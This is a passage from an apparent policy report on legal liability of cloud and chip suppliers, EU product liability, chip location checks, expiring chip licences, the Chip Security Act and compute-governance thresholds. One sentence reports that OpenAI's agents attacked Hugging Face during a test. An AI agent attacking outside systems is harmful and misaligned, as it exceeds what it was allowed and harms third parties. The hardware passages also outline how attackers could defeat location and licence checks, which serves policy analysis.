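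All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson thought the majority had gone too far. Sotomayor wrote that it "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She pointed out that Congress had offered internet providers legal protection if they cut off repeat infringers. Under the majority's rule, providers hardly need that protection, so they have little reason to cut off repeat infringers to get it.

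For a cloud provider, the likely results are roughly these:

| What the provider did | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|
| Knew that some customers, somewhere, commit crimes on its chips | Not liable |
| Ignored repeated complaints about one customer | Not liable for copyright infringement after *Cox*; uncertain for other wrongs |
| Knowingly helped a customer set up the attack | Probably liable |
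| Advertised itself to criminals as a host that ignores complaints | Probably liable |

*Cox* is a copyright case and *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism law, so neither prevents a state court from finding that a provider was itself negligent. Other courts have been cautious too. In May 2026 a federal judge dismissed anti-terrorism claims against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by victims of the October 2023 attacks on Israel, who alleged that weak customer checks had let Hamas move money. The judge took the concern seriously but found too little connection between Binance's conduct and the attacks, according to JNS's *Federal judge dismisses Oct. 7 victims' lawsuit against Binance*. He also dismissed the state-law claims, but the victims can file those again.

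BIS can therefore punish a supplier whose knowledge would not be enough to make it liable to victims. Export law treats deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge, while under *Taamneh* even actual knowledge is seldom enough for liability without more active help.

### Chips found in Russian missiles

The closest test of a chip maker's liability for diverted goods is a group of five lawsuits that do not involve AI chips. Ukrainian victims and their families filed them in Dallas in December 2025 against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser. One concerned a Russian attack on a children's hospital. *Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2025) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the companies knew or should have known that intermediaries were passing their parts to Russia and Iran, and failed to screen distributors properly. Their lawyers compare this to handing something dangerous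 to a person known to be violent, which can be negligent in Texas even though that person does the harm.

Intel said it had suspended shipments to Russia and Belarus after the war began, and that it follows export law and holds its distributors to the same standard. The companies moved the lawsuits to federal court, which combined them into one case. The plaintiffs first opposed the move and then accepted it. Their lawyer, Mikal Watts, said the government had told three of the companies that their practices broke export law, but gave no details, according to Curriden (2026), in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*.

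*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) describes a hearing in May at which the lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that finding a company's chip in a missile doesn't prove that the company did anything wrong. The lawyer said that the weapons contained parts from many manufacturers and that nobody had shown how the company's chips got there. Intel's lawyer said that only the federal government can regulate exports. When the judge, Sidney Fitzwater, asked how anyone could tell what ordinary care required, a lawyer for the victims answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." The companies also said that the victims had missed the two-year deadline for suing, and the victims replied that war suspends it.

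Judge Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July because the victims had not shown that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the attacks. But he also ruled that federal law did not block the claims (Curriden 2026, *Judge*). Complying with export law may therefore not protect other chip makers from state negligence claims, although other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

The judge let the victims revise their complaint, and in August the companies asked him to dismiss the revised version. At a hearing on 6 November he seemed doubtful that Texas law imposed any duty on the companies, according to Brewer (2026), in *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*. He had apparently made no further ruling by early December. The Home Depot decision helps the companies, but the victims can distinguish it because Home Depot's cargo did not cause the crash, whereas they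 say that the chips guided the missiles and that the companies had repeated warnings.

Because the victims are suing for negligence, they also don't have to prove that the companies knowingly helped Russia. Mexico claimed knowing help when it sued American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim in 2025.

Ukrainian families filed a similar suit in New York in August 2026 against Ubiquiti, a network equipment maker. They claim that Ubiquiti's long-range wireless links were a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*.

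Victims of diverted AI chips would find it easier to trace the chips but harder to connect them to an attack. A data centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and has a serial number, so investigators can follow it more easily than a part that costs a dollar. But a missile leaves wreckage with the manufacturer's name on its chips, while if a hostile army used a smuggled H100 to train a model that planned the strike, nothing at the scene would identify the H100.

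### Defective products in Europe

Europeans hurt by a defective product can sue under product liability law without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the directive won't apply to most chips now in European data centres.

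Member states have until the same date to pass laws implementing the directive. If a state is late, its residents generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret to fit the directive as far as they can.

Under the directive, "product" now includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive also covers components and "related services", which are digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. The European Commission's original proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system.

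Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used professionally. The restaurant and the bank would therefore get nothing, but a family that lost its photographs because of a fault in a storage device could claim.

A victim can choose among many companies to sue. Suppose a faulty accelerator in a Taiwanese server miscalculates, and the AI service puts a stroke patient at the bottom of the queue. The patient could sue the AI company over its software, the server maker, or Nvidia, which had the chip made and sold it under its own name. A firm that made a defective component, such as the memory, could also be liable. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.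 If there is neither, the patient can sue any fulfilment company that stored, packed or dispatched the product for the seller, but not ordinary parcel and freight carriers. Distributors can be liable if they fail to name a supplier. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* also lists some online platforms. If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them.

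None of these companies can avoid liability by putting a cap in its terms. If an intruder used a flaw like the one in AMI's firmware to tamper with the scans, the manufacturer could not reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the intruder. The manufacturer could also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe, even if the product was sound when sold.

Proving that one chip miscalculated on one night would be very hard. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove in full, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows it is likely. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, but a company that never recorded the error will have little to disclose.

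The data centre operator is mostly outside the directive, because it sells a service. If the seized pump had a casting flaw, the pump's maker could owe the patient compensation even if it was not careless, but the operator that never tested the standby would face only an ordinary negligence claim. A cloud provider's position is less clear. Rented computing seems to fit the definition of a related service, since the scanning software can't work without it. But the directive is not meant to cover services as such, and the provider can argue that it sells general-purpose computing, so a court will have to decide.

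### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Many economists and lawyers think the law should place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a version of this idea in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, a defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the broader theory in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

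Suppose monthly tests of the standby pump cost the operator $12,000 a year. Without them, there is a 1% chance each year of an outage that costs outsiders $10 million, an average loss of $100,000 a year, so the tests are clearly worthwhile. The outsiders could protect themselves instead, but if 5,000 shops and restaurants each paid $20 a month for a backup payment service, they would spend $1.2 million a year, 100 times what the operator would spend on the tests.

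The economic loss rule removes most of the operator's financial reason to test its pumps. If the operator owes its tenant only the day's rent of $67,000 from the earlier lease example, a 1% annual risk of owing it costs the operator about $670 a year on average. Operators have other reasons to test their pumps, such as keeping their tenants, and resilience laws increasingly require it.

The argument is harder to apply to customers who commit crimes. Suppose a cloud provider has 50,000 customers, 20 of whom will each do $1 million of damage. A $200 check on every customer would cost $10 million, and if it caught five of the 20, it would prevent only $5 million of harm. A closer check on the 500 customers who had drawn complaints, at $1,000 each, would cost $500,000. If that also caught five, it would prevent harm worth ten times its cost. On these invented figures, the provider is the cheapest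 preventer only after it receives a specific complaint.

A provider liable for everything its customers did would probably go much further. If it earns $1,200 a year from a small customer and could owe $1 million for that customer's crimes, it should close any account with more than about a 1 in 830 chance of belonging to a criminal. It would turn away hundreds of honest customers for each criminal it stopped. Security researchers would probably be among the first to lose their accounts, because testing a bank's defences with permission looks much like attacking it. The provider would also have a strong reason to read its customers' data, and smaller providers might not be able to afford the checks. Cox similarly argued to the Supreme Court that it would have to disconnect whole households, hospitals and universities because of one user's actions.

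This is a good argument against making providers liable for every customer, but a weaker one against making them liable for ignoring a credible warning about a particular customer. Even that narrower duty would need limits, because copyright owners' software can send thousands of notices and a competitor could send false ones. Lawmakers could require evidence from the complainant and give the customer a few days to reply, with faster action during an attack. After *Cox*, American courts can no longer create such a duty for copyright, so Congress would have to.

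## Building rules into chips: location checks, licences and limits on use

A supplier's legal responsibility often depends on what it knew, but a chip designer may not know where its chips went after a server maker resold them. Some proposals would use the chips themselves to check their location or enforce rules. A chip could prove roughly where it is, stop working unless someone renews its licence, or block certain kinds of work. Designers could put these functions, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, in the chip, its firmware or its server.

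### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and smugglers could fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. During manufacture, the designer puts a secret key in each chip. A matching public key lets anyone check the chip's signature but not forge it.
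2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature. This shows which chip replied, and the new number shows that nobody recorded the reply earlier.
5. The server works out how far a signal could have travelled in that time and halves it, which gives the chip's greatest possible distance.

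Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore 5 milliseconds after the server contacts it, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China's southernmost province, Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre, by using the full speed of light in the calculation.

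| Delay there and back | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Hainan or mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip is not in China.

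A fast reply can show that a chip is in a permitted area, but a slow one doesn't prove that it was smuggled, because the network may be busy or the route indirect. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. The method locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so it works only if nobody can copy the key.

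Researchers have demonstrated the use of timed replies to check the location of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Google reportedly uses a similar method to track its own chips and protect them against theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

### What location checks would cost and achieve

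In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which rated the main ways of checking chips' locations on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based verification, and physical inspections rated higher than other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video.

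CSET prefers a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grows. Nvidia and Supermicro also often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason to keep customers happy, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

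The software could be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Most of the expense may come from following up failed checks. For example, if a system covered a million chips and 0.1% failed each month for innocent reasons, inspectors would have to make 100 visits a month even if phone calls settled nine cases in ten. At $5,000 a visit, that would cost $6 million a year.

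CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have "significant shortcomings" that others have largely overlooked. A critic in Tech Policy Press goes further, arguing that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. The argument about context is stronger, because in the Johor example every chip would pass a location check while the operator broke the limit on Chinese use.

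CSET recommends letting each company choose its own method during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones. A single body should know where every chip is meant to be, even after a resale. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Smugglers often buy through shell companies that then disappear, so if the duty fell only on each chip's latest owner, there would often be no one left to hold responsible.

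### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025, mainly to help customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

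Customers install an open-source program that reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest chip generations, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how auditors will verify locations. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

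The tool would help an honest neocloud answer a supplier's questions quickly. A smuggler would not install it, and Nvidia would notice only if it had a list of chips that should be reporting. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location or inventory checks for exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026.

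The Chip Security Act requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including timed replies and periodic on-site audits. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the audits would suit data centres that are cut off from the internet.

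It is less clear who chooses the mechanism. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, companies would choose it and carry the main responsibility, while the Commerce Department could demand more. Rehman, however, reads the committee's text as leaving the choice to the department.

The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill had:

| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 text | Deadline in the May 2025 bill |
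|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic mechanism on exported chips | 1 year after enactment | 180 days |
| Commerce makes a rule on reporting | 1 year after enactment | 180 days |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | 1 year |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it finds them appropriate | Up to 2 years after the assessment | No longer compulsory, as it was in 2025 |

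If the March text became law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030.

The reporting rule would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. They would also have to report signs of tampering, but would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An unanswered ping could therefore trigger a report without any evidence of smuggling. A supplier that learned of such a failure and kept selling to the same buyer would find it hard to claim later that it knew nothing.

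Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects to "periodic" audits. Owners who know when the auditors are coming have time to hide evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. Rehman also regrets that the text allows but doesn't require Commerce to record every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, it may be that no single body knows where each chip should be.

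The Act is one of three measures that congressional leaders agreed to put in the final defence bill. Eastland's unnamed sources said it had changed very little, but the final text is not yet public, so the deadlines could differ from those above.

### Is the technology untested?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster has an interest in it as a sponsor of the bill, but he has also designed chips and could probably follow the discussion.

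CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop". This is consistent with the industry's claim, because software can be feasible to develop and still be untested. The trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it.

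The industry's objection has weakened since March, because Nvidia now requires its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had softened his opposition to such laws in a private interview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. But Fleet Intelligence runs at customers that agreed to install it, so its use there doesn't show how well the method would work against someone trying to defeat it.

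### Licences that expire

Even a perfect location check can't stop a smuggled chip from working. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster originally also planned to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a separate bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

To enforce a licence, a chip could send a random number to the licence issuer, which would sign a message containing the number and a computing allowance. The chip would check the signature, then reduce the allowance as it works, and slow down or stop when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, so the basic idea has a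 commercial precedent.

If only one part of the chip checked the licence, an attacker could target that part. The researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small checking circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Designers might add a simpler version to existing chips through a firmware update, but an attacker with physical access could bypass it more easily.

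The issuer must also decide how long a licence lasts. A smuggler who steals a chip with a 90-day licence can use it for up to 90 days. A one-day licence would stop the smuggler sooner, but if the issuer's servers failed for as long as Amazon's did in October 2025, many honest customers' chips would stop too. If every licence had at least a week left, none would expire during such a failure.

### A second processor that checks the first

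A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would enforce more detailed rules. In *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against those rules. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

Suppose two countries agree that neither will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without telling the other. The guarantee processors in each cluster would count the operations and combine their totals, so that a developer couldn't hide a large run by spreading it over many chips. The processors could then prove that the total was below the limit without revealing the model or its data. The rules could change later, but only with the approval of parties named in advance.

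For proof of past work, the enclosure only needs to reveal tampering. To enforce a rule on future work, it would have to disable the accelerator permanently, for example by blowing tiny fuses, before an intruder could get around the rule.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative, and uses the more cautious rating where sources disagree.

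| Design | What the chip designer must provide | What the server maker must provide | What the operator must do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A protected key in each chip and software to sign replies | Records linking each chip to a server and buyer | Let the chips reply, or admit inspectors | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research |
| Expiring licence | A counter, a signature check and a way to slow or stop the chip | A reliable way to load licences | Renew licences on time | Needs research, though existing security features could support a basic version soon |
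| FlexHEG | Access to the chip's data and the power to stop its work | Space, power and cooling for a sealed unit | Run the approved rules and repair machines without breaking the seal | Needs research |

Retrofitting could reduce the designer's role. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, which another company might be able to make. Building the processor into the accelerator would be more secure but take longer. They estimate that such chips would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work, or between late 2030 and late 2034 if Nvidia started in January 2027. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027.

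They are confident some version would work, but accept that early ones might be less secure. Ansari doesn't think any of these designs has to be completely tamper-proof, and suggests copying nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In his blog post on the H20 dispute, Nvidia's David Reber also called kill switches single points of failure. He distinguished them from features that the owner chooses and controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

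Reber also cited the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government planned to keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal permission could listen to calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could get around this arrangement and still use the encryption, and the plan soon collapsed.

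This is a strong objection to licences and any flexHEG that can disable chips, but it hardly applies to the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 draft prohibited features that could weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable the chip without due process. It left harsher measures, such as slowing chips down, to later study. A timed reply gives the server no way to switch anything off, though it does add code that could contain flaws, as any update might.

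### Who pays when the mechanism is wrong

If a location check misses a smuggled chip, the smuggler is still the one who broke the law. A supplier that used an approved method and reported its failures would have a good defence. If the check wrongly flags a chip, the operator has to prove where the chip is, and its next order may be delayed.

A wrongly refused licence would cost far more. Suppose an American licence issuer makes a clerical error, and 10,000 chips at a cloud provider in Frankfurt drop to 1% of normal speed, so that together they do the work of 100. In the earlier example of a one-day outage, the developer renting this many chips lost $3.88 million in revenue.

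The developer might not get a service credit for slow chips, and the chips' warranty covers faulty parts, not a refused licence. If the issuer were a US government agency, American law would bar most negligence claims against it for losses suffered abroad. The developer would therefore bear nearly all of the loss, despite having no influence over the mistake. A law that required licences could prevent this by making the issuer compensate customers for wrongful refusals and give notice before slowing any chips.

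At least in theory, the hospital's stroke patient would have a better claim in Europe under the new product liability directive. But the directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, and a court would have to decide whether an American export rule counts as such a requirement.

A flexHEG could also destroy a chip by mistake, for example if a technician's repair looked like tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore list rare false alarms and easy maintenance among their goals. Salpekar and colleagues describe a 32,000-GPU job at Meta that had about seven hardware interruptions a day. If each led to a repair, and one repair in 1,000 set off the enclosure, Meta would lose two or three units a year. It could easily afford that, but each loss might lead to a dispute with the manufacturer over whether the technician or the sensor was at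 fault.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that hardware mechanisms don't create institutional accountability by themselves. They can block or record an action, but a law or contract still has to settle who is liable for a mistake.

### Who should hold the keys

Location checks give the least power to whoever runs them. A landmark server shows its operator roughly where a chip is, which a competitor might like to know, but it can't harm the chip. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems better than having Nvidia run them, since Nvidia loses a customer if a chip fails a check.

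Whoever holds the licence issuer's signing key can stop the chips by declining to renew their licences. An attacker who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running, and one who shut down the issuer's servers could eventually stop everyone's chips. The key holder could also abuse this power. For example, a government in a trade dispute could threaten to let a rival's data centres shut down, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable.

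Several governments could share control so that none could act alone, but the effect depends on how many must approve each renewal. If five governments hold parts of the key and all five must approve, any one of them can shut down the other four by refusing. If three approvals are enough, three governments can still shut down the other two by refusing. Chips could instead run until a majority ordered them to stop, which would protect honest users better, but a smuggler could block the order by disconnecting the chips. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one of the parties doesn't answer.

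Chip designers already have some power to limit how their chips are used. Accelerators with secure boot run only firmware that the designer has signed, so the designer could in principle write an update that restricts them. For protection against this, customers rely on the designer's reputation and on being able to examine or postpone updates.

Any organisation given the keys to a licensing system would need to show who inside it controls them. Nvidia would have had difficulty doing this in early December 2026. According to Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who questioned both men, Huang told lawmakers that the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, was in charge of export compliance, and Teter said the next day that he wasn't (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer two days before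 Teter's interview.

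## Proposals to govern AI through compute, set against existing duties

Location checks and expiring chip licences are part of a wider set of proposals known as compute governance, which means overseeing AI by controlling computing power or using information about it. Export controls already do this for one purpose, keeping advanced chips from China. Supporters of compute governance would use the same supply chain to find out who is training the most powerful models, and sometimes to stop them.

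*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Building a model takes algorithms, data and compute, and anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Compute is different in four ways. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a big building that draws a lot of power; a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies design and make nearly all the best chips.

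Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help governments in three ways. Visibility means knowing who is building powerful AI, for example through reports from cloud providers. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, such as by giving university researchers cheap access. Enforcement means acting against people who break the rules, if necessary by cutting off their access to chips. The 19 contributors, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, disagreed widely about which of these policies were desirable.

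Sastry and colleagues think it would not be enough to regulate AI the way governments regulate most products, by controlling how people sell and use them. A finished model can run on a few machines, so regulators could never find every copy, especially after a theft. Some dangers could also arise inside the developer's company before it releases a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which supports this concern.

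Satellite pictures show giant data centres but not the GPUs in a cloud provider's ordinary sites. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a building doesn't reveal which models run inside it. Someone has to report that information.

Most proposals fall into four groups:

| Proposal | Who would carry the duty | Existing instrument it could build on | Missing power or information |
|---|---|---|---|
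| Reporting large clusters and training runs | The cluster's owner and the AI developer, with the cloud provider confirming the figures | EU AI Act notices; EU energy reports; the unfinished US customer identification rule | A US law requiring cluster reports; an EU duty on the company that hosts the training |
| Licensing large-scale compute | The data centre operator or cloud provider, or the developer if each training run needs a licence | Export licences; Singapore's data centre licences | The power to refuse a domestic customer on safety grounds; an agreed safety test |
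| Caps or pauses | The developer, with the cloud provider enforcing them | The EU's power to withdraw a model from sale; emergency power cuts in Texas | The power to stop a training run because of the model; a way to tell safety research from other research |
| Verifying agreements between states | Governments, which would have to open their companies' sites to inspectors | Export inspections; location checks on chips; nuclear inspection methods | A treaty; a reliable count of each side's chips |

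Governments created nearly all the existing instruments for other purposes, such as saving energy or preventing blackouts, and the powers these instruments grant are limited to those purposes.

### Who has to report

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 came closest to full reporting. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies about their industrial capacity. Developers had to report on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its top speed was at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 50,000 H100s.

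At Abilene, these duties would have fallen on different companies. Oracle owns the hardware, so it would have reported the cluster, while OpenAI would have reported any large model it trained there. An official who saw a huge cluster and no declared training run could have asked why. No federal rule has replaced either duty since President Trump revoked the order.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must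 publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Neither law's threshold creates a duty for the company that hosts the training. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Putting the main duty on the developer makes sense, since it knows what it is training and why, but the regulator then has to rely on the developer's own calculations. A cloud provider could check those calculations against its billing records, yet neither law requires it to. The Commission could fill part of this gap with little extra work. Data centres in the EU already report their owner and installed power each year, and also asking for the number of AI chips would give the Commission a rough register of clusters.

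Malaysia is planning to require applicants to build data centres to disclose their operators, locations and GPU numbers, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, the trade minister says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so an applicant using only Chinese-made chips might not have to declare any. An analyst told The Straits Times that colocation operators may not know much about who ultimately uses the machines. Malaysia's digital ministry expects to bring a separate data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

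Reporting also creates risks. A regulator that knew about every large cluster and training run would hold information worth stealing, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and its staff might later work for a company that had reported to it.

### What 750 chips can train

Suppose a company rents 750 H100s, the most that a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 export rule. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the job achieves 40% of that, the 750 chips together do 750 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about 13 months to complete 10^25 operations and about 11 years to complete 10^26. (The earlier figure of two years for 10^26 assumed 8-bit numbers and chips that never waited.)

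The same calculation works for other rules that apply above a certain size:

| Rule | Purpose | Size in H100s | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports | Saving energy | About 400 | 2 years | 20 years |
| US export limit | Keeping computing power from Chinese companies | 750 | 13 months | 11 years |
| Singapore's data centre licence | Keeping services running | About 8,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
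| US cluster reports (revoked) | Overseeing powerful AI | About 50,000 | 6 days | 2 months |

Only the revoked American rule identifies clusters that could train a leading model within a few months. The export limit applies to much smaller clusters, and it measures computing speed, whereas the training thresholds measure total computation. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 chips for 13 months and cross the EU's threshold without anyone needing an American licence. An American developer with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in a month, and the export rule would not apply if the chips were in Texas.

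Both results follow from the rule's purpose. BIS wrote it to protect its existing restrictions on Chinese companies, so the records it requires will mostly show who owns a data centre's customers and very little about what those customers train. A government that wanted to oversee training could reuse the ownership questions, but it would have to add others about how long customers keep the chips and what they do with them.

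### When a model needs less training

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) say in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that lawmakers like compute thresholds because they are easy to apply. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test the model until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the thresholds as an initial filter before closer scrutiny.

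A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, it covers more models as companies spend more. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) put the number of systems above 10^25 operations at three or four in March 2024, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. Second, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 25 months and could then fall below the EU's threshold.

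Heim, Anderljung and Belfield reply that the most capable models will still come from whoever uses the most compute, as long as more compute keeps making models better. This argument works for worries about whoever is furthest ahead, but less well for a fixed danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a virus, because that ability takes less compute every year. A threshold could then give governments a couple of years to prepare, but it couldn't keep the ability rare.

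Some specialised models need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations. Biden's order set a special threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, which would still have missed a model of AlphaFold 2's size. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield concede that a threshold low enough to catch dangerous models of this size would also burden many harmless ones.

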